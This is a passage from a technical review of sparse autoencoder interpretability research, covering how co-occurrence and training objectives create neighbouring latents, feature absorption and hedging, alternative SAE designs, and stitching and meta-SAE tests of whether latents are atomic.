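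With 200 dimensions, words of the same kind, such as verbs, names or sports terms, formed distinct clusters on a UMAP map. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but became stronger again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. We would expect both changes from the argument about weights. Other mapping methods also produced clusters, but most of the evidence for them is visual.

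The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns in data, gives a circle even when applied directly to the word counts. The autoencoder had therefore reproduced a pattern already in the text. Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week also formed a circle.

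A smaller experiment used twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation, and their arrangement depended on the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in 2022, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. Six opposite pairs need six dimensions, so the network used the correlations when it had too few dimensions for the pairs and removed interference when it had enough.

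In real text, some groups of related words become perpendicular at fewer dimensions than others. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals still lay in an ordered pattern, probably because the months are more frequent and so get their own dimensions sooner. The same network may therefore have some related features that are neighbours and others, just as closely related, that are nearly perpendicular.

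### Overlap and filtering in the same network

An autoencoder can also combine helpful overlap with ReLU filtering for the same word. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder recovers a value of about 0.2 for it instead of 1. Words such as "December" raise this value, and in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", the other words improve the estimate. If a passage has the seasonal words without "Christmas", the negative constant and the ReLU bring the estimate back to zero. The contributions from the months nearly cancel if all twelve occur together.

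The arrangement works less well for words outside their usual context. The autoencoder explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in ordinary passages, but their recovered value is near zero when they occur alone, because the autoencoder mostly infers these words from context. Words for which it explains less than 30% of the variance still form meaningful clusters, so a direction can lie near related directions even if the network has not stored that concept accurately. A meaningful position therefore does not show that a feature should have its own entry in an ideal dictionary.

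Prieto and colleagues also tested how much the model relied on the ReLU. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered 522 words, the most frequent ones, at their chosen threshold. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear readout. Most of the words that the network stores well therefore still need filtering, so constructive interference adds to the 2022 account without replacing it.

Co-occurrence cannot explain every geometric pattern either. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one city to another among the 1,000 most populous American cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two were correlated in the data. The network still learned directions for the coordinates, and a linear probe fitted on some cities could place others on the map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions,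 and to 22% when they removed them. Nearby cities had similar representations because the network needed their coordinates to do the task.

### What single directions miss

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Incidental interference saves space, because a network can reuse the same dimensions for features that hardly ever occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". Structural interference reflects a relationship that the network needs to represent, such as the order of the weekdays. In both cases, an SAE returns a list of directions that does not indicate which features belong together.

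Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. A table of the overlaps between features would show the two groups, but only if someone had listed the features in a convenient order. Ivanov and colleagues instead use the frame operator, $F = WW^\top$. For any direction of length one, it gives the sum of the squared overlaps of all the features with that direction, and it stays the same however we order them. With the plane along the first two axes, it is

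$$F = \begin{bmatrix} 3/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The values on the diagonal are the eigenvalues of $F$, and the directions that share an eigenvalue make up an eigenspace. The plane of the triangle has eigenvalue 3/2 because it holds three features in two dimensions, and the axis of the coin has eigenvalue 2 because it holds two features in one dimension. Ivanov and colleagues then calculate what share of each feature's squared length falls in each eigenspace. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane and "heads" entirely on the axis, so the method recovers both groups without using the features' names.

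Cosine similarity is misleading in this example. "Rock" and "paper" have a cosine of −0.5, while "rock" and "heads" have a cosine of 0. A search for neighbours would therefore miss the relationship between "rock" and "paper", and would rank the unrelated "heads" as closer to "rock" than "paper" is.

The frame operator alone does not always separate the groups. If we add a second coin along a fourth dimension, its axis also has the eigenvalue 2, so the two coins share one eigenspace. The frame operator also does not show whether interference is structural or incidental, because three unrelated features that happen to form a triangle have the same eigenvalues as rock, paper and scissors.

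Ivanov and colleagues prove that if a network uses its capacity completely, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs of the toy model, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the networks came close to this condition. They fit it least well for the sparsest features, some of which were spread over several eigenspaces. The features in these runs were absent at most 99% of the time, and many features in language models are probably much rarer, so the result may fit language models less well. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified the capacity condition only in toy models. To check it in a language model, a researcher would first have to estimate the feature directions, which in the toy models are the columns of $W$ by construction.

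### From toy models to language models

Constructive interference makes Mendel's thought experiment much less convincing. The listener has a list of when each feature is present, and so can work out how often any two occur together. For words in an autoencoder, the listener can recover the clusters and circles by training another autoencoder of the same size on the list. In this setting, the positions follow from the list, the number of dimensions and the training objective. It is less clear whether this amounts to understanding, since 100 million features have about 5 million billion pairs. A small number of patterns that summarised these pairs would help a lot.

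The map of cities shows why the reply is incomplete. The cities' arrangement depends on what the network computes, so knowing when each city is present would not be enough to reconstruct it. Prieto and colleagues also cannot rule out a theory that replaces feature directions altogether, because they assumed in their experiment that words are the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

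These experiments also have not tested constructive interference in a large language model. Prieto and colleagues came closest with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. It produced semantic clusters and a circle of months. But they trained it to report which words had already appeared in the text, so its task was still to remember words that occur together. A language model predicts the next token, and learning to do this might bring "Monday" and "Tuesday" together simply because similar words follow them. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring latents tend to fire in the same passages. This fits the co-occurrence account, but it would also fit the next-token explanation if words with similar uses tend to share topics.

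The difference in objective could matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues point out that one toy model with a quadratic loss favours a single large group of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms many small ones. A more direct test would be to train language models that differ only in weight decay, or in how often two topics occur together in the training text, and check whether the feature directions move as predicted. Researchers would still have to find those directions, and if they used an SAE, its sparsity penalty could create some of the closeness they were trying to measure.

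## How much of the closeness does the autoencoder's training create?

A sparsity objective can produce neighbouring latents from features that the network represents as perpendicular. Suppose the network represents a parent feature, "dog", and two child features, "labrador" and "poodle", as perpendicular unit vectors $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The child features never occur without the parent, so text about a labrador has the activation vector $p + c_1$, and text about a poodle has $p + c_2$.

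A dictionary could copy the network, with one latent for each feature. Or it could merge the parent into each child:

$$m_1 = \frac{p + c_1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad m_2 = \frac{p + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Dictionary | Latents active on labrador text | Activations | L1 penalty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $p$ and $c_1$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | $m_1$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

As with "the" in mathematical prose, merging lowers the L1 penalty without harming the reconstruction. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging needs one active latent instead of two, which frees a place among the $k$ for reconstructing something else. The merged latents are neighbours:

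$$m_1 \cdot m_2 = \frac{p \cdot p + p \cdot c_2 + c_1 \cdot p + c_1 \cdot c_2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With fifty breeds, the SAE would have fifty latents with a cosine of 1/2 between every pair, far above the 0.08 or so expected of a nearest neighbour by chance in Gemma 2 2B. The latents would form a tight cluster on a map, even though the network represents the breeds in perpendicular directions.

The cosine between merged latents depends on how strong the parent is relative to its children. If the parent has strength $a$ and each child has strength $b$, the cosine is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$. It is 0.8 when the parent is twice as strong as each child, and 0.2 when the parent is half as strong.

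### Splitting and absorption

If every dog in the text has a named breed, merging produces feature splitting, and the SAE has no latent for "dog". If some text mentions a dog without its breed, the SAE also needs a latent for $p$. This latent fires only when no breed latent already supplies $p$, which is called feature absorption. The latent for $p$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each merged latent.

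*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that absorption lowers the loss. In the proof, the degree of absorption is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The parent's latent keeps the decoder direction $p$, but its encoder subtracts $\delta$ times the child feature. The child's latent has the decoder direction $c + \delta p$. The reconstruction stays perfect for any such $\delta$, while the summed activations on an input with both features fall from 2 to $2 - \delta$.

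The proof does not require decoder directions to have length one, though many SAEs do. With that constraint, the sum is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. It still decreases throughout, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction is smaller.

Chanin and colleagues also trained a four-latent SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two independent features. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

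Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied, because a merged latent represents a fixed ratio of the two features. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's latent added a correction of 0.22. The formula with unit-length directions gives these values for $\delta = 0.78$. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, so it does not require a strict hierarchy.

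Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using spelling, where the right answer is known for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples followed by text such as "dog has the first letter:", and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token. They then compared each probe with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and found that no SAE matched the probes.

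One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Removing everything in the latent except its S component had no significant effect.

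Their absorption rate counts tokens that the probe classifies correctly even though all the main latents for the letter are off. To be counted, a token must also have one other latent that points at least slightly towards the probe direction and affects the answer much more than any other latent does. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. It probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents absorb the parent feature together or the main latent still fires weakly.

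In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own SAEs and report absorption rates that vary a great deal between models. The rate was 19% for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 15% for one on Llama-3-8B, and under 1% for one on Qwen3-8B.

These experiments are stronger evidence that absorption happens than that it causes much closeness. The "short" latent has a component of only 0.12 along the S direction. If a latent for "small" had the same component, this would add only $0.12^2$, or about 0.014, to the cosine between the two. The main S latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, so its overlap with "short" along the S direction adds only about 0.07, less than we'd expect for the nearest random direction. One absorbed spelling feature therefore cannot make the latents for two words obvious neighbours. Twenty shared features of this size would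 give a cosine of 0.29, and Chanin and colleagues suspect that the "short" latent has absorbed other features related to the word.

Splitting in the same SAEs was easier to interpret. In layer 0, one latent responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of split is necessarily harmful, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them. They detected splits by checking whether a classifier improved markedly when it could use one more latent, and found more splits in sparser SAEs.

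### Combinations without a parent

An autoencoder can also merge features that have no hierarchy. In the earlier example of a network with three colours and three shapes, the sparsest dictionary has nine latents such as "blue square". If the six underlying features are perpendicular, "blue square" has a cosine of 1/2 with the four latents that share its colour or its shape, and 0 with the other four. Neighbours created by this kind of merging, called composition, share a colour or shape that a person would recognise, so a researcher who inspected them would have no reason to suspect that the network represents blue and square separately.

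Composition does not always create neighbours, however. A toy network with two dimensions can store two colours in opposite directions along one axis and two shapes in opposite directions along the other, so the four colour-shape combinations lie at the corners of a square. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the corners, whose directions are perpendicular or opposite. Some SAEs still learned combinations when three quarters of the inputs contained only a single colour or shape.

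Whether this counts as an error depends on the data. If every input has both a colour and a shape, the four corners describe the activations completely, and nothing in the data shows which axes the researchers had in mind. Inputs with only a colour would provide that information. An SAE that still learns combinations after training on many such inputs has lost a distinction that was in the data.

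### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrower SAEs can mix features in a different way. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this mixing, called hedging, in SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and a parent feature $p$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with a child feature $c$ on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction, about $0.96p + 0.29c$, mixes the two features. It slightly distorts inputs with the parent alone but recovers part of the child, which lowers the error to 0.07.

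A stronger L1 penalty does not stop a parent feature's latent from including some of a child feature that has no latent of its own, because the child occurs only when the parent's latent is already active. If the two features are merely correlated, a strong enough penalty can stop this. If they tend not to occur together, the latent instead includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

*Feature Hedging* measured hedging in language models by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, adding 64 latents to each and training them further. It compared the old latents' decoder directions with those of an SAE that had the same extra training without the new latents. If the old latents had been mixing in features that now had their own latents, their directions should change along those of the new latents. They changed more along those directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536,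 and the effect was far stronger at 4,096 latents and below.

Hedging can produce neighbours when two latents mix in the same missing feature. At the strength in the example, this adds only $0.29^2$, or about 0.08, to their cosine. But a narrow SAE lacks many features, and two latents on related subjects may mix in several of the same ones.

The number of active latents can cause much greater distortion. Consider a TopK SAE with one latent for each of two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each feature occurs alone on 15% of inputs, and they occur together on 10%. With $k = 2$, latents that match the features reconstruct everything. With $k = 1$, the same latents lose one feature whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.10. The SAE does better with these directions:

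$$\frac{2f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{5}} \quad \text{and} \quad f_2$$

The first latent now handles inputs with $f_1$ alone and inputs with both features, and the error falls to 0.05. The two latents have a cosine of 0.45, although the features have a cosine of 0 and the SAE has enough latents for both.

Setting $k$ too high instead stops the objective from singling out the true features. With $k = 2$, any two directions that can produce $f_1$ and $f_2$ as positive combinations also give a perfect reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, likewise argues that the wrong sparsity level produces correlated directions.

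The results of the spelling experiments also depended on the sparsity level. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents tended to be usually right when they fired but missed many words, while in those with a high L0 they caught more words but also fired on the wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers, though the best value also differed between letters.

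### What an optimal dictionary allows

These examples assume a known list of features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the L1 objective, whatever data it describes. The answer is a condition on how latents fire in relation to their directions. For two latents $d$ and $j$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, where $j$ is sometimes off, it reduces to

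$$\min_{d\ \text{off}} z_j \;\le\; (1 - \cos\theta)\,\mu_j \;\le\; \max_{d\ \text{off}} z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, and $\mu_j$ is its average over all inputs. The minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which $d$ is off.

Let $d$ be a latent for "dog" and $j$ one for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the latents point in the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for a parent and its child therefore cannot be optimal, however the network stores them. Splitting satisfies the condition by removing the "dog" latent and keeping only the breed latents, while absorption does so by narrowing "dog" to "dog of no listed breed", which is off on some labrador text.

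Dorrell derives a related result for features that the dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular. The same pressure causes hedging.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of the 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the condition on the kind of web text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired whenever a latent for "as" or "like" did, so the two became parent and child, which they had not been in training.

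The test supports the theory, but it provides little information about neighbours, because two latents can pass whether they have a cosine of 0.9 or are perpendicular, as long as each sometimes fires without the other. Dorrell's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal optimum that isn't constrained by the limits of an actual encoder. They are mainly useful here for showing that we can't conclude a network lacks a general feature just because its SAE has no general latent that fires alongside the specific ones.

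According to the same theory, as the number of latents grows without limit, splitting continues until each ray of data (a set of inputs in the same direction from the decoder's offset) has its own latent. This is because the SAE can lower its L1 penalty by replacing two latents that activate on the same input with one that points directly at that input. The ICML 2026 abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* says that splitting can stop, while the full paper describes it as continuing indefinitely. The two descriptions are consistent if the data has a limited number of rays.

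In that limit, the cosine between two latents is the cosine between two inputs after subtracting the offset. Labrador text and poodle text have similar activation vectors because both contain $p$. This similarity exists before merging, which turns the feature the two inputs share into a similarity between two dictionary entries. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has two separate features with nearby directions.

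### Changing the objective

If training creates much of the closeness, a different objective should reduce it on the same network. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, provide one such test. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, the smallest of which uses only the first few latents. Those latents must reconstruct the input without the rest, so they tend to learn general features. Including a general parent feature in a more specific latent then has less benefit, because the parent's own latent is needed anyway.

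Jin and colleagues compared this design with three others on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The baseline was Batch TopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per input. OrtSAE adds a penalty on high cosine similarity between decoder directions. Their own method, C²R, penalises neighbouring latents according to how strongly they activate. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, and the values below are averages over five training runs.

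| Design | Mean cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.9628 |

The reconstruction score compares the model's output with and without the SAE. It is 1 if the SAE changes nothing and 0 if using it is no better than setting the activations to zero.

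The Matryoshka SAE gives the cleanest evidence because its loss has no cosine term. Random directions would have a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09 at this width. Matryoshka reduces the excess over that value from about 0.24 to 0.10, so roughly 60% of the excess closeness in the standard SAE depends on the objective. Jin and colleagues found similar drops in Llama-3-8B, from 0.333 to 0.180, and in Qwen3-8B, from 0.268 to 0.142.

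Matryoshka training does little harm to reconstruction, and on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher than the baseline. Hedging is a less visible drawback. *Feature Hedging* argues that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and it found strong mixing in dictionaries of a size range that easily includes the smallest nested dictionary in this experiment, which had 2,048 latents. Some of the remaining closeness could therefore also come from training.

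An L1 penalty adds activations within each input, while C²R takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over a batch. In a batch with 20 inputs that contain only the parent and 5 that contain both parent and child, the L1 penalty is 30 for separate latents and about 27 for absorbed ones, so it favours absorption. The C²R sums are $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.2$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.6$ for absorbed ones, so C²R favours separate latents. C²R applies this penalty only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and multiplies it by the square of their cosine.

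The advantage disappears if the parent feature rarely occurs alone. Jin and colleagues checked their trained SAEs and found that the mathematical condition under which C²R discourages absorption held in 88.1% of the absorbed pairs.

C²R brings the mean cosine almost down to the random value without worsening reconstruction, so an SAE can represent these activations well without close neighbours. But this does not show that the network's own features are spread out, because the penalty would also push apart latents for features that lie close together. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress legitimate overlap.

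Their results also show that features can be close even when absorption is rare. The standard Qwen3-8B SAE had a mean cosine of 0.268 with an absorption rate of only 0.7%. In a version of C²R that penalised all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell below 3%, but the mean cosine rose to 0.57 and reconstruction worsened. First-letter absorption therefore cannot account for most of the closeness, although the rate does not measure the merging of other features.

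Spreading latents apart also does not guarantee a more useful dictionary. One test measured how well removing latents changed what a classifier could detect about one concept without affecting others. OrtSAE scored 0.006, barely above Batch TopK's 0.005, despite the much lower cosine similarity between its latents. C²R scored 0.023. Matryoshka, which had the least absorption, scored highest at 0.037, even though its latents were closer together than those of OrtSAE or C²R.

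In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the dictionary and test the method on GPT-2 Small. The method assigns each child latent to a parent and lets the child fire only when the parent does. It trains each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input as well as possible. During training, it moves inactive children to parents that have more left to explain.

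Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs. Their latents were slightly closer to their nearest neighbours than Matryoshka's, but much farther from them than a standard TopK SAE's, and they reconstructed the activations better than either. Their main drawback was a large number of dead latents. In the same comparison, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also aim to learn hierarchies, had the best reconstruction but more absorption and closer latents than the standard SAE, so a hierarchical design does not reduce closeness by itself.

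Cao and colleagues also found that firing patterns alone can make unrelated latents look like parent and child. For example, a latent for times of day and weekdays was weakly active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore count two latents as parent and child only if both directions point partly towards the child concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe. In the dog example, the probe for labradors might point along $p + c_1$. The latents for $p$ and $c_1$ would then both pass the test even if they were perpendicular, so a dictionary can represent a family of related concepts without making its members neighbours.

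## Can latents be divided, and do small dictionaries miss features?

If wide SAEs merge simpler features into their latents, we should be able to split those latents into simpler ones. If narrow SAEs describe the same features as wide ones, only more coarsely, adding latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one should contribute little new information. Leask and colleagues tested both ideas, mainly on their eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They concluded that narrow SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of wide SAEs are often not atomic.

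### Adding latents from a wider SAE

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can insert a latent from one SAE into another and measure how the error changes. The inserted latent keeps its own encoder and decoder direction. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post by Bussmann, Leask and colleagues (2024), first described this method, which is called stitching.

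Suppose the narrow SAE leaves an error $r = x - \hat{x}$ on some input, and the new latent adds $f d$, where $f$ is its activation and $d$ is its direction, with length one. The squared error becomes

$$\|r - f d\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d) + f^2$$

Adding the new latent lowers the error if $r \cdot d$ is more than $f/2$, meaning that the narrow SAE is missing more than half of what the latent would add. If the narrow SAE already has an identical latent, the reconstruction includes its contribution twice and the error rises.

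Leask and colleagues added each latent of the 1,536-wide SAE on its own to the 768-wide SAE, and computed its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower SAE. Adding a latent tended to lower the reconstruction error when this similarity was below about 0.7, and to raise it when the similarity was higher. They call latents below the threshold novel latents, because they seem to carry information that the narrower SAE lacks, and those above it reconstruction latents, because they seem to represent something it already covers.

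By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the narrow SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The narrow SAE's error was 0.48 higher than the wide SAE's on inputs where this latent was off, and 0.77 higher where it was on. That is consistent with the narrow SAE missing the feature, although a more precise version of an existing latent would also reduce the error on inputs where it is active.

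Chance differences between training runs cannot explain most of the 657 novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so only 6% would have counted as novel.

Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The wide SAE has an error of 2.22, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement from doubling the width. Some of this improvement comes from having more latents active at once. The forum post describes "Frankenstein" SAEs, built by combining novel latents from SAEs of several widths and retraining the decoder. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But a Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 latents had about 110 active on an average input, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

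To turn the narrow SAE into the wide one, Leask and colleagues also had to replace the latents that the two have in common. They linked every pair with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. For example, a swap might replace the narrow SAE's latent for a broad topic with three latents from the wide SAE for its subtopics. Almost every swap reduced the number of active latents.

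The effect of swaps on reconstruction error is less clear. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask et al., 2024), an earlier workshop version of the paper, describes the error as falling steadily from one width to the next. The full paper also reports that swaps improve reconstruction on average, but its appendix shows that a swap generally raises the error. Both could be true if a few swaps lower the error a lot, or if a group of latents works better once the others from its own SAE are in place. The whole series of swaps has to lower the error because it ends at the wide SAE, but a typical swap seems to increase sparsity and make reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

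These results count against part of the 2023 conjecture by Bricken and colleagues, namely that a narrow dictionary summarises the true features at lower resolution. Such a summary would have a coarse entry covering "make sure". The results do not show that every dictionary must be incomplete, because the conjecture concerns what happens as the width grows without limit.

### How much the threshold decides

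Whether a latent is classed as novel or reconstruction depends on a cosine similarity threshold that Leask and colleagues chose after looking at the data. According to the forum post, 0.7 was chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because it is close to $1/\sqrt{2}$.

In a simple case, the right cosine threshold is exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Suppose an input contains $f d$, and the narrow SAE has one related latent, whose direction has cosine $c$ with $d$. Its best reconstruction leaves $f(1 - c^2)$ missing along $d$. Adding the new latent helps if this is more than $f/2$, which means $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$.

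The rule is less reliable when the narrow SAE can reconstruct an input by combining several latents. A latent for an equal mixture of three perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.58 with each. If the narrow SAE has a latent for each feature, it can reconstruct the mixture perfectly, yet the mixture would count as novel under the rule. This was probably uncommon in GPT-2, because latents well below the threshold lowered the error in nearly every case.

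Gemma 2 2B may be different. Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and found that adding a new latent began to do harm at a cosine of about 0.4. A single match at 0.4 would leave 84% of the latent's contribution missing, so adding it should have helped. Three perpendicular matches at 0.4 would supply about half of the contribution, which suggests that wide latents in Gemma more often combine several narrow ones. But the Gemma Scope SAEs use a different sparsity penalty, which could also have moved the threshold.

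A percentage of novel latents means little without the threshold used, since the threshold has to change from model to model. The percentage also varies between pairs of SAEs. It is 43% for the narrowest pair, while the forum post gives about 35% and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as one third for each doubling of width. A "novel" latent may also be only partly new. A latent with a cosine of 0.65 counts as novel even though 42% of its squared length lies along a direction that the narrow SAE already has.

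### Why a wider SAE may prefer combinations

Some reconstruction latents closely matched *several* latents in the narrow SAE. We would expect this if the wide SAE had combined features, but not from feature splitting, because a latent split from a broader one should have a single parent.

In the example of coloured shapes, one "blue square" latent is sparser than separate latents for colour and shape. Width matters because covering every combination this way can take many more latents. Three colours and three shapes need nine combined latents or six separate ones, while twenty colours and twenty shapes need 400 combined latents or 40 separate ones.

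An SAE with 40 latents has to learn mostly separate colours and shapes to cover everything. One with 400 has enough latents to give every combination its own, and its training encourages this. So making an SAE wider can replace atomic latents with less atomic ones.

### Taking decoder directions apart

*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) looks for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. This meta-SAE learns to rebuild each decoder direction as a sum of a few meta-latents, the entries in its own smaller dictionary.

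Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents to represent each direction. In the best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. If those directions were uniformly random in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5%. Training the meta-latents would raise that figure somewhat, but 55% is still strong evidence that the latents share components.

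The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents). When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. Combinations of latents from a narrow SAE can therefore approximate many of the wide SAE's latents.

To test whether the decompositions make sense, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the other four candidates were random latents, which would usually concern unrelated subjects. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description from examples of the latents that use that meta-latent, including the latent to be identified.

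### Does the network use the parts?

The coloured shapes example differs from the Einstein one because "blue" and "square" rebuild the "blue square" direction exactly, whereas in GPT-2, 45% of the variance is left unexplained. For a typical latent, the unexplained part of the direction has a length of about 0.67, compared with 0.74 for the explained part.

That remainder could be noise, or it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In the second case, the network might have a separate feature for Einstein, and the SAE's latent would mix that feature with more general ones, much as a latent for labradors can absorb the direction for "dog". The latent would not be atomic, but an ideal dictionary would still need an entry for Einstein.

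Shared components can also come from the network itself. A meta-SAE trained on the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues would probably find a "science" meta-latent, even though their features were single words by design. Some of Leask and colleagues' decompositions also look like associations. Their latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. California has little to do with what Android is, but the two often appear in the same articles.

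Meta-latents may not be atomic either. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, points out that a small meta-dictionary has to use shared directions because it has too few latents to represent each decoder direction separately. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents would recover the colours and shapes from the nine coloured shapes, but one with nine could assign a meta-latent to each combination, which is sparser because only one is active at a time. How far a latent seems to divide therefore depends partly on the meta-SAE width the researcher chooses.

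An intervention would be better evidence than the 55% figure, which only describes the geometry of the decoder. If the network uses "German" as a separate part of its representation of Einstein, removing only that part should change what the model predicts about his language or nationality without affecting what it predicts about his physics. The spelling experiment by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues comes close, because the S component of their "short" latent was enough by itself to produce the latent's effect. That is causal evidence of a usable part, but only for one latent and one task.

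Human-readable parts are weak evidence that training has discovered much about the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used groups of five latents to predict known concepts, and SAEs with partly frozen, random components did only slightly worse than fully trained ones. Sensible-looking groups can therefore arise even when training has discovered little.

### Atomic for what purpose?

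Levinson suggests that "Einstein" may be a good dictionary entry even though it can be divided. This becomes a problem when someone steers the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations to change the output. Steering with "Einstein" could also push the model towards German or astronomy.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define an atomic unit as one that a given explanation does not divide further. By that definition, Einstein could be atomic in an account of how a model recalls who developed relativity, but composite in an account of how it chooses a language. This requirement is weaker than the one for an ideal dictionary, whose units would have to be atomic for every purpose. Zhang and Wang also stress that meeting their criteria does not show that later layers use the units.

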